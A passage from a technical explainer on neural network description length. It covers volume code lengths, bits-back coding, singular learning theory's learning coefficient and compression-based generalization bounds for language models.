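For Llama-2-7B at the lightest pruning setting, SliceGPT alone reduced the file by 9.38%, and adding bits-back coding brought the reduction to 14.13%. On a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the additional saving is roughly 5 billion bits. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose slightly from 6.86 to 6.98. Across the models, some scores on three question-answering tests rose a little and others fell a little.

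The small changes arise because 16-bit arithmetic can't undo a rotation exactly. The encoder corrects the largest errors by sending corrections that take up little space. He and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for models with only a few bits per weight.

This experiment shows that bits can be recovered in practice, and that the reduction in code length can be worthwhile. But the rotations, like permutations, can be applied whatever function the model computes, so they don't give simple functions shorter codes than complex ones.

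### From bits to training examples

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) connects the volume code length with learning. In its setting, a network called the *teacher* gives each input one of two labels. The learner has N labelled examples, drawn independently, and a wider network called the *student*. The learning procedure, Guess and Check, draws the student's weights at random from the prior and tests the resulting network on the training examples, repeating until a draw labels them all correctly.

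Let p be the probability that a single draw computes the teacher's function, so that −log₂ p is that function's volume code length. On average, one in every 1/p draws computes this function. Such a draw always passes the test, so Guess and Check usually stops within about 1/p draws. The network it selects therefore comes from a list of roughly 1/p candidates, all drawn without reference to the training data.

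Now consider a bad candidate, one that gives the wrong label on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It gets N random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). With 1/p candidates on the list, the chance that any bad one passes is at most about e^(−εN)/p. Buzaglo and colleagues have to do some extra work because the number of draws is itself random and depends on the data, but this adds little to the result. If

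N > (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then the selected network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (The theorem assumes that p is less than 1/2 and δ less than 1/5.)

The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit of code length counts as 0.69. Each extra bit doubles the length of the list, and 0.69/ε more examples are enough to halve the chance that a given bad candidate passes. For an error of 10%, that is about seven examples per bit.

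A similar bound applies to all the weight settings that fit the training data. If we replace the 3 in the formula with a 6, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the settings with an error of ε or more make up less than a fraction δ of those that fit. For a given ε, this fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Bits-back coding also shows why p matters. If Bob wants only the training labels, Alice can send him any weight setting that fits them, picked at random in proportion to the prior. The net message length is minus the logarithm of the share of the prior that fits the labels. This is at most −log₂ p, since every setting that computes the teacher's function fits them. The same quantity appears as a KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family of theorems that limit the average error of randomly chosen predictors. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a standard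 PAC-Bayes bound gives their result for the average error, while their theorem covers a single random draw.

### Padding in a description

Under a uniform prior, all weight settings are equally probable, so a rule that picks the most probable one cannot choose between them. Functions can still differ greatly in probability. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with a language in which every description has the same number of bits, say 1,000, but the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. If a function has a 50-bit description, including the marker, the other 950 bits can take any value, so at least 2^950 of the 2^1000 possible strings describe it. Its volume code length is therefore at most 50 bits, even though writing out any one of these strings takes 1,000.

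Simple functions lose their advantage if we remove the padding and make all valid descriptions of up to 1,000 bits equally probable. A function with a short description is then no more probable than one with a long description, assuming that each function has only one. A uniform prior over parameters favours simple functions only if the parameters have redundancy of the right kind. A prior that explicitly makes short descriptions more probable also favours simple functions, without padding.

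### Counting copies of the teacher

In a neural network, the free weights of dead units act as padding. Buzaglo and colleagues count them for networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher has the same number of layers as the student, but its layers are narrower.

The student computes the teacher's function if, in each layer, one group of its units has the same weights and biases as the teacher's units, and every weight leading into this group from the student's other units is zero. The other units can then compute anything, because nothing they produce reaches the output.

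Let M be the number of weights and biases that these conditions fix. A random draw gets each one right with probability 1/Q, so p is at least Q^(−M), and the volume code length is at most M·log₂ Q bits. Write k_l for the number of units in the teacher's layer l and h_l for the number in the student's, with layer 0 as the inputs. Each of the k_l units in the group has h_(l−1) incoming weights and a bias, so for plain units the bound is

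Σ k_l·(h_(l−1) + 1) · log₂ Q bits,

where the sum runs over all layers after the inputs.

In this bound the student's width multiplies the teacher's, because each spare unit has to have a zero weight to every working unit in the next layer. Buzaglo and colleagues improve on it with *scaled units*, which multiply their weighted sum of inputs by one extra adjustable number before adding the bias. Common techniques such as batch normalization use similar scaling. If the scale and the bias are both zero, the unit's output is zero for any activation function with σ(0) = 0, such as ReLU or tanh. Two zeros are then enough to make a unit dead, no matter how many units it leads to. The bound becomes

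Σ (k_l·k_(l−1) + 2h_l) · log₂ Q bits.

For a student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one output and 4-bit weights, and a teacher whose hidden layers have 10 units each, the bound is about 48,000 bits for plain units and 20,000 bits for scaled units. A full weight vector for the plain student takes 4.4 million bits, and the plain teacher's weights take about 4,500.

The same proof works for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units. It would also work with other conditions that guarantee that the network computes the teacher's function. Counting more of the fibre could only lower the bound.

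### A thousand hidden units, of which ten are needed

The count is easy to follow weight by weight in a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose the student has 100 inputs, 1,000 plain hidden units, one output and 4-bit weights, while the target function needs only 10 hidden units. The student computes the target function if 10 of its hidden units each have the right 100 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights are right, with 10 matching the teacher's and the other 990 equal to zero.

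| | Number of weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One full weight vector | 101,000 | 404,000 |
| Free incoming weights of the 990 dead units | 99,000 | 396,000 |
| Weights that have to be right | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The 10-unit network alone | 1,010 | 4,040 |

The volume code length is therefore at most 8,000 bits, about 2% of the bits needed for the full weight vector. It is still nearly twice the code length of the 10-unit network, because setting the outgoing weights of 990 units to zero takes an extra 3,960 bits.

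The 8,000-bit limit counts only weight settings in which ten particular hidden units in the student reproduce the teacher's. If the teacher's ten units are all different and all have nonzero outgoing weights, there are 1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ways to assign them to the student's units. Counting all these assignments saves about another 100 bits and lowers the limit to about 7,900, though the free weights save almost 4,000 times as much.

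Here, bits-back coding amounts to storing a file inside the network. Alice sets the 990 outgoing weights to zero and writes 396,000 bits of her compressed file into the incoming weights of the same units. She then sends the whole weight vector, which takes 404,000 bits. Bob finds the units with zero outgoing weights and reads the file from their incoming weights. Since 396,000 of the bits sent carry the file, the function itself takes 8,000 bits.

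Each extra hidden unit in the student adds 404 bits to the code length of the full weight vector but only 4 bits to the bound on the volume code length. Scaled units would not help in this example, because with a single output, one zero weight is enough to make a plain unit dead, while a scaled unit needs two zeros.

The theorem guarantees an error below 10% with 95% probability given about 55,600 training examples. A standard bound that counts every possible weight setting of the student requires 2.8 million for the same guarantee, or about 28,000 if the learner knows in advance to use a 10-unit network. The guarantee for random sampling in the wide network therefore requires about twice as many examples as the standard guarantee for a learner that knows the right width. All three numbers are upper bounds on the examples needed, so learning might succeed with far fewer.

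These examples also show compression in the ordinary sense. Sending 55,600 yes-or-no labels one by one takes 55,600 bits. With bits-back coding, Alice can send a network that reproduces all of them using a net total of at most 8,000 bits.

### Limits of the theorem

The bound depends on how finely the weights are quantized. With 32-bit weights, the 2,000 weights that have to be right would take 64,000 bits, and the theorem would require about eight times as many examples. For continuous weights, an exact match has probability zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues prove a separate theorem. It covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the training inputs lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For generic data, they found that this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, which makes the result no better than the one for quantized weights.

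The theorem also requires a narrow teacher to exist, which restricts the functions it covers. In the example, the ten working units respond to only ten directions in a 100-dimensional input space, so changing the input at right angles to all of them does not affect the output. This restriction matters less for convolutional networks, since their inputs usually have few channels (three for a colour image).

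Buzaglo and colleagues used the test errors of two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to calculate how narrow a teacher would have to be. For ResNet18, with an error of about 30%, the bound would require a perfect teacher with one eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, the teacher could have only one twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights. Nobody has shown that such teachers exist, and Buzaglo and colleagues point out that standard training might fail to find them even if they do.

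Wrong labels also lengthen the description, because a student that fits every training label has to reproduce the mistakes, and random mistakes have no short description. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for networks with binary weights. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, a network needs roughly 0.47 extra weights per training example to memorize the mistakes, so the description keeps growing with the data.

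Harel and colleagues prove that for large training sets in which inputs rarely repeat, a random network that fits all the labels has an error of about 18% on new labels with the same noise. The teacher's own error would be 10%, and guessing would give 50% if the two labels were equally common. Fitting the noise increases the network's error, but the network still learns much of the teacher's function.

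If the teacher makes some errors, one can instead accept a student that fits the training data almost as well as the teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Finally, the theorem is about random draws, and nobody trains large networks that way. In the example with 1,000 hidden units, it guarantees only that about one draw in 2^8000 will fit the training data. Earlier experiments with Guess and Check could handle only a few dozen training examples. Gradient descent finds solutions much faster, but it may not find them in proportion to their volume. Among the settings that fit, only an exponentially small fraction have large errors on new data, so gradient descent would have to be strongly biased towards those settings to generalise badly. The theorem doesn't rule out such a bias, so testing for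 it requires experiments that compare gradient descent with random sampling.

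## How volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens

With continuous weights, tightening the tolerance ε increases a function's volume code length, by many more bits for some functions than for others.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies this rate. In this theory, a weight setting counts if its average loss on new data is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. If the data come from a function that the network can compute, the loss above the minimum is the KL divergence from that function, and the settings that count are the function's fibre and a thin margin around it.

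### Three losses on a square

Suppose that a network has two weights, a and b, both uniform between −1 and 1, and that ε is 0.0001.

The loss a² + b² is zero only when both weights are zero. It stays within the tolerance on a disc of radius 0.01, which covers 0.0079% of the square, so the code length is 13.6 bits. The loss a² doesn't depend on b, so its low-loss region is a strip. The strip covers 1% of the square, giving a code length of 6.6 bits.

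The earlier network f(x) = a·b·x has loss (ab)² when the target is the zero function. This loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the region where it stays below 0.0001 is a cross along the two axes. The cross covers 5.6% of the square, which corresponds to 4.2 bits. The zero function had the same 4.2 bits before because (ab)² is below 0.0001 whenever a·b is within 0.01 of zero, and only then.

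A dead unit produces this kind of cross. If b is a hidden unit's incoming weight and a is its outgoing weight, either can take any value when the other is zero. The two lines of exact solutions cross at the origin. The region within tolerance is wider near the crossing, where both weights can be as large as 0.1 at once.

| Loss | Share of the square | Bits at ε = 10^(−4) | Bits at ε = 10^(−8) | λ | m |
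|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 13.6 | 26.9 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | √ε | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (ab)² | √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 4.2 | 9.9 | 1/2 | 2 |

### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Watanabe showed that volumes follow the same law far beyond these examples. If the weights lie in a bounded region and the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then as ε goes to zero the volume behaves as

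c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, the positive integer m is its *multiplicity*, and c is a positive constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to the neighbourhood of a single weight vector, so each vector has its own λ and m.

Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so it adds about λ bits to the code length. The increase is one bit for a² + b² and half a bit for a². For (ab)², halving the tolerance adds 0.41 bits at ε = 10^(−4) and 0.45 bits at 10^(−8), and the increase approaches half a bit as ε shrinks.

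The multiplicity matters much less than λ. In the network a·b·x, the zero function and x/2 both have λ = 1/2, but x/2 has multiplicity 1 because its two curves of solutions never cross. The zero function's code is 3.0 bits shorter than that of x/2 at ε = 10^(−4) and 3.9 bits shorter at 10^(−8), and the gap keeps growing very slowly as ε shrinks.

If none of a network's d weights is redundant, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The width of the low-loss region is then proportional to √ε in each of the d directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Statisticians call models of this kind *regular*, and all others *singular*. Each flat direction removes one factor of √ε and lowers λ by 1/2.

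The 784–512–10 network from earlier has 407,050 weights. With tanh units and squared error, a function that needs all 512 hidden units has λ = 203,525. If a function needs only 256, the other 256 can be dead, which frees 200,960 weights and lowers λ to 103,045 or less. The 512! orderings of the units multiply the volume by a fixed number, which changes c but not λ.

λ can depend on how slowly the loss rises as well as on the number of flat directions. The loss a⁴ has no flat direction in a, but it rises so slowly that λ is 1/4. For a product of even powers, such as a²b⁴, each weight with exponent 2k contributes 1/(2k). λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of weights that share it. The loss a²b⁴ therefore has λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For (ab)², both weights contribute 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

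Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities extends this rule to every analytic loss. It guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the loss, piece by piece, into a product of powers. If the new coordinates shrink areas near zero by a factor u^h, the contribution of u becomes (h + 1)/(2k). For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The power u² gives k = 1, and a small patch of the new coordinates covers an area proportional to |u|, which gives h = 1. So λ = 1, as in the table.

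Different parts of one fibre can have different values of λ. The smallest value determines the exponent for the whole fibre, because the volume around the other parts shrinks faster. So at a tight enough tolerance, nearly all of a function's volume lies around its most degenerate settings.

### Changing coordinates

Suppose the loss is a² + 100b² instead of a² + b², which changes only the units of b. The disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, and the code length at ε = 0.0001 rises from 13.6 to 17.0 bits. The increase is the same 3.3 bits at any smaller tolerance, so λ is still 1.

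Lau and colleagues prove that the same holds for any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change can stretch some parts of weight space and shrink others, but near a given point it scales volume by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume is therefore between c₁ and c₂ times the old one at every tolerance, so c can change but λ and m can't. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the corresponding result for analytic changes of coordinates at points away from the boundary of weight space. Changing the prior also doesn't affect λ if both priors have smooth, positive densities.

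This is useful in ReLU networks, for example, where rescaling a unit changes how sharply the loss curves in each direction without changing the function. Flatness measures based on curvature therefore differ between equivalent settings, while λ does not.

λ can change under a reparameterization that lacks a smooth inverse. For example, replacing the weight a with u³ turns the loss a² into u⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. The new network computes the same functions as the old one, so λ depends on how the parameters map to functions as well as on the function itself. This is one reason researchers dispute how λ relates to simplicity.

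In a large network, c can also matter more than λ at any practical tolerance. Replacing w² with 100w² in the loss for each of a million weights adds 3.3 million bits to the code length without changing λ. Suppose one function's code is 3.3 million bits longer than another's because of c, but its learning coefficient is smaller by 100. Each halving of the tolerance closes the gap by only 100 bits, so the tolerance would have to halve about 33,000 times before the function with the smaller λ had the shorter code.

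### A code built from volumes

Urdshals and colleagues use the law to prove a theorem about description length. Alice wants to send Bob n data points, drawn independently from a distribution q. They share a network architecture and build a two-part code from it:

1. They choose a tolerance ε and agree on a finite list of distributions, such that everything the network can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from some entry.
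2. They give each entry a codeword as long as its volume code length. (The volumes of neighbouring entries can overlap, so this assumes that the list spaces its entries carefully.)
3. Alice finds the distribution that fits her data best and sends the codeword of the nearest entry. She then encodes the data with that entry.

The cost of this code is its *redundancy*, the number of extra bits compared with a code based on q itself. A tighter tolerance makes the codeword longer but the encoded data shorter. In natural logarithms, the codeword costs about λ·log(1/ε), and the mismatch between the entry and q costs up to about nε. The sum is smallest when ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a tolerance of this order, Urdshals and colleagues prove that the redundancy is

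λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

For a million data points, these two terms come to 19.9 bits if the excess loss behaves like a² + b², 10.0 bits if it behaves like a², and 6.2 bits if it behaves like (ab)². In a regular model the leading term is (d/2) log n whatever the data, so it can't make one function's description shorter than another's. In a singular model λ depends on q, and functions that leave more of the network unused can have a smaller leading term.

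The best choice of weights can also change with the amount of data. To leading order, a solution's total code length is n times its loss per data point plus λ log n, where n is the number of data points. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 lower than another's, but its λ is 50 higher. The lower-loss solution then has the shorter total code length only when n exceeds about 670,000. Watanabe's theory predicts such switches for Bayesian learning. For ordinary training, the evidence of similar switches is only experimental.

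The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent q exactly. The weights must lie in a bounded region, the loss must be analytic, and no outcome may have a probability below some fixed positive minimum. ReLU has a kink at zero, so ReLU networks do not in general satisfy the analytic condition.

Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independence a "severe theoretical weakness" for language, because neighbouring words in a text depend on one another. For initial training on text, they suggest treating each chunk that fills the model's context window as one data point. This doesn't cover later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

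The theorem also concerns the limit of large n. The bounded term includes −log c, which does not grow with n but could be very large for a network with billions of weights. The theorem shows that a code based on volume achieves this redundancy, but it does not rule out that another code describes a particular function in fewer bits.

### From volume to bits per weight

A computer stores each weight on a grid of possible values. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument that a small λ should allow a coarser grid. If neighbouring values are a distance h apart, rounding can move a weight vector anywhere within a small cell of volume about h^d. To keep the increase in loss below ε, it is enough that the whole cell lies inside the low-loss region. They replace this condition with a simpler one, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. The number of values per weight is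 proportional to 1/h, so the bits needed per weight are roughly

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

Here the argument drops the constant c and a smaller term that comes from the multiplicity.

A grid cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For two weights a and b with loss a² and ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or a spacing of about 0.1. Rounding a to this grid can move it by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. Because the loss depends only on a, a needs about 6.6 bits and b needs none. The formula gives the right average, but a grid with the same spacing for every weight has to be fine enough for the most sensitive one.

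### Estimating λ

Exact values of the learning coefficient λ are rare, because finding one generally requires a resolution of singularities. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes them for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer, which match previously known values when there is a single input. The main large-scale model with an exact formula is the *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices without activation functions. Aoyagi published the formula in 2024.

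For other large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. If volume is proportional to ε^λ and we draw weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−t × excess loss), the average excess loss of the draws is λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ. For example, if the excess loss is a² + b², each squared weight averages 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/t and λ = 1.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses this relationship with t = n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. It draws samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small step. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss of a random batch, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise.

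The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for ResNet18 image classifiers, where the true values are unknown. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) made the test on deep linear networks stricter. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the solutions, but Lau and colleagues had sampled around randomly chosen ones, where λ could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose λ they could calculate. SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight overestimated λ at typical solutions, though their estimates varied less.

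The results also depended heavily on the overall step size. Every method was right on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was right on average. With a deep linear network, one can adjust the step size until the estimate matches the known answer, but for a language model the answer is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that in a small transformer, SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning.

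Existing theory does not guarantee that these methods sample correctly. The standard proofs require the slope of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance from some point. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its slope grows too fast when N is two or more. Researchers do not yet know why the estimates are often good anyway.

### Quantizing the Pythia models

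Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved at many points in training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they rounded all the weights to evenly spaced values, choosing the range of the grid to keep the loss as low as possible. They looked for the critical number of quantization levels, the smallest number at which rounding raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around that point.

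Both the estimated λ and the critical number of levels increased during training. Within each model, the relationship between them was close to linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

Urdshals and colleagues excluded every checkpoint after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable there. For the 14-million and 70-million-weight models, they also excluded step 90,000 itself, where their quantization method failed. Some of the remaining checkpoints appear in the plots but not in the fits. The linear relationship therefore holds for part of training.

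Training time could also explain the correlation. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives curves of much the same shape as plotting it against λ. Other quantities that rise steadily during training might therefore fit about as well. An experiment that varied λ while holding training time fixed would be more informative.

The straight-line fits also differ slightly from the formula. They treat λ as linear in the number of levels, while the formula predicts that λ is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

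The formula and the experiment differ more seriously in the number of bits. With λ = 500, 14 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.00004 bits per weight, while the coarsest usable grid in the experiment has three values and takes 1.6 bits per weight. Unless the estimates of λ are far too low, nearly all the bits must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the constant c or the most sensitive weights.

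Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but for the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. Models with a higher λ also mostly tolerated less random noise proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare with λ.

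Urdshals and colleagues see the quantization results partly as a check on the estimates of λ, which they doubt for several reasons. One is that they consider the estimated values unrealistic. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, while a regular model with 6.9 billion weights would have λ = 3.45 billion.

The sampling may also have strayed too far from the trained weights to measure the limit of small tolerances. Urdshals and colleagues set t to 30, so even an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks' loss averaged 3.3 higher than the trained model's, well above the tolerance of 0.5 in the quantization test. The theoretically recommended t made the estimates unstable, and other settings change the result. They therefore compare estimates only within a single model, using the same settings throughout its training.

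## Why the code length of one weight vector may be enough

Researchers can only estimate the volume code length of a large network, and the estimates are uncertain. A weight code length can be exact, because Alice can write the weights to a file, Bob can decode it and check that the network works, and anyone can count the bits. On this view, a short file for one well-chosen weight vector is enough to describe a learned function. The file's length can also be used to guarantee how well that network will predict new data.

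### From file size to error

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a prefix code for weight vectors before they see any training data. Alice then finds a network that gets all n training examples right, and its codeword has L bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's error on new examples is at most

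(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

As in the proof for Guess and Check, a network with an error above ε gets n random examples right with probability less than e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ·2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the bound. A network with an L-bit codeword and an error above this bound therefore gets every example right with probability at most δ·2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, 2^(−L) summed over all codewords is at most 1, so the probability that at least one such network gets every example right is at most δ.

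The proof does not depend on how Alice found her network, so this theorem covers weights found by gradient descent as well as weights drawn at random. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues covers only randomly drawn weights.

Most networks make some mistakes on their training data. For these, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a similar bound, which for error rates is

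training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

In principle, L could also be a volume code length, because the functions' shares of the prior also add up to at most 1 and all the settings in a fibre have the same error. But this requires a proven upper limit on the volume code length, which an estimate from sampling does not provide.

Error bounds based on regions of weight space usually don't apply to the trained weight vector itself. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes, then fitted around each one a broad Gaussian distribution of weights that still gave few errors. They proved error bounds of 16–22%, but only for a network that draws new weights from this distribution for every prediction.

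Bounds from held-out images were much tighter, at around 3%. Testing the network on new data therefore often gives a better guarantee. A compression bound is more useful as an explanation, because it connects the network's accuracy to the length of its description.

### Degeneracy in a weight code

A code that uses the same number of bits for every weight wastes many bits on choices that don't affect the function. Alice can avoid much of this waste while still sending a single weight vector.

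One way is pruning, which removes weights or whole units that have little effect. Alice can set all the incoming weights of a dead unit to zero, and a suitable code describes a long run of zeros in a few bits. If two units are duplicates, she can add the second unit's outgoing weights to the first's and then set all the second unit's weights to zero.

Another way, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for in 1997, is to use low precision along flat directions. A small rounding error raises the loss much less in a flat minimum than in a sharp one, so the weights need fewer digits. As Dziugaite and Roy describe it, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training method looked for flat minima by maximizing the logarithm of the volume of a connected region with low error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked a large volume to a short, low-precision code.

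In simple cases the two lengths are equal. In an earlier example, bits-back coding took a net 4 bits to send a weight between −1 and 1 that could lie anywhere in an interval of width 1/8. Alice and Bob could instead agree on 16 values spaced 1/8 apart, starting at −15/16. At least one of these values always lies in the interval, so Alice can send the weight by naming that value in 4 bits, and she no longer needs another file to send.

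Low precision alone works less well when a flat direction involves several weights at once. Suppose the output depends only on the difference a − b. Rounding either weight changes the output, so both seem to need many digits. But Alice can subtract b from both weights, which makes the second weight zero and leaves only a − b to send. In general, she can search the fibre for the member with the shortest codeword.

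### Codes for language models

Lotfi and colleagues were the first to obtain better-than-guessing bounds for language models. They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but computed all the changes to the weights from a much shorter list of numbers. Bob can generate the random starting weights himself, so Alice only has to send the list.

For a network with 124 million weights, they proved that the average loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits. However, the restricted network had a measured loss of 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 network, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. For the ordinary network, the bound was 70.76 bits, which is too high to be useful.

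Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed the need for special training by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. The dataset has so many tokens that rounding an existing model's weights makes its code short enough. Using public versions with 2 to 4 bits per weight, they obtained bounds better than guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits for each of the dataset's 1.2 trillion tokens. Unlike the earlier bound, this one covers only new continuations of texts in the dataset, not new texts.

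Rounding can't take a code below one bit per weight, even if training has hardly changed the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get around this by encoding the training process instead of the final weights:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model called the student, and use the same random seed to generate a numbered list of text batches from it.
2. Alice also has a teacher, a model that she is training on real data. She uses it to select a batch from the list in such a way that her selections follow the teacher's distribution.
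3. She sends Bob the number of the selected batch, and both train their copies of the student on it.
4. They repeat this with the updated student until training ends.

Bob finishes with exactly the same weights as Alice. The number of bits needed for each step is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when they already make similar predictions. As in bits-back coding, Alice saves bits because any suitable batch works.

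Qiu and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of computing power. The codes took about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per training token, and the number of bits per weight fell as the models grew. They gave better error bounds than 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm. For a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter total codes.

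These codes are less explicit than a file of rounded weights. To find a suitable batch, Alice may have to search a list whose length grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the lengths of the messages without producing them. Alice can search faster by sending the text in smaller blocks, but this makes the code longer. The code also describes the student, so an existing model must first teach a new one.

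### A few thousand bits, or eighty

Codes can be much shorter if Bob already has a trained model and Alice sends only a change to it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, for four kinds of task. Their final update has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to the full weight matrices.

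Each number takes one of five values. For programming tasks, more than 80% of the numbers had the value nearest zero, so a code that uses fewer bits for common values needed only 3,342 bits for the whole list. Another 80 bits specify the five values and 4 bits record how many values there are, for a total of 3,426. A code with 3 bits for every number would take 12,036 bits in total.

With 504,885 programming problems and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the error bound is 4.9 percentage points for the shorter code and 9.1 for the longer one. Zhu and colleagues also allowed for random variation in the model's answers and for testing it on only a sample of the problems. Across the four kinds of task, the codes ranged from 3,426 to 7,987 bits, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy.

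They found these updates of 3,984 numbers by first training a much larger update with reinforcement learning, then training the small one to imitate it. Only the small update counts towards the code length, so Alice can use as large a network as she likes while searching for a short description.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) reached even shorter lengths in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, using models that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. For Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion weights, their smallest update has one number for each of 32 layers. The numbers take 64 bits, at 2 bits each, and their shared scale takes 16, for a total of 80. Recording the random seed and the choice of settings takes a few more bits.

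On a dataset with 792 training examples, they proved that this judge's error is at most 38.2%; its measured error was 14.3%. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, which trains far more numbers, had a lower measured error of 11.2% but a bound of 100%. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the ordinary updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and their bounds were still 100%.

The guarantee remains valid, but the code length of eighty bits measures only how much the fine-tuning added to the language model. The original 8 billion weights count as zero bits because Bob has them before he sees the new examples.

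### Volume under the same code

Every prefix code for weight vectors also defines a prior. If the codeword for w has ℓ(w) bits, we can give w the probability 2^(−ℓ(w)). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1. (If they add up to less, the remainder goes to no weight vector.) A function's volume under this prior is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(w)) over its fibre. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, and the largest term belongs to the shortest codeword, so

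−log₂ Σ 2^(−ℓ(w)) ≤ min ℓ(w).

The volume code length is never more than the shortest weight code length under the same code. The two are equal only if just one member of the fibre has a codeword.

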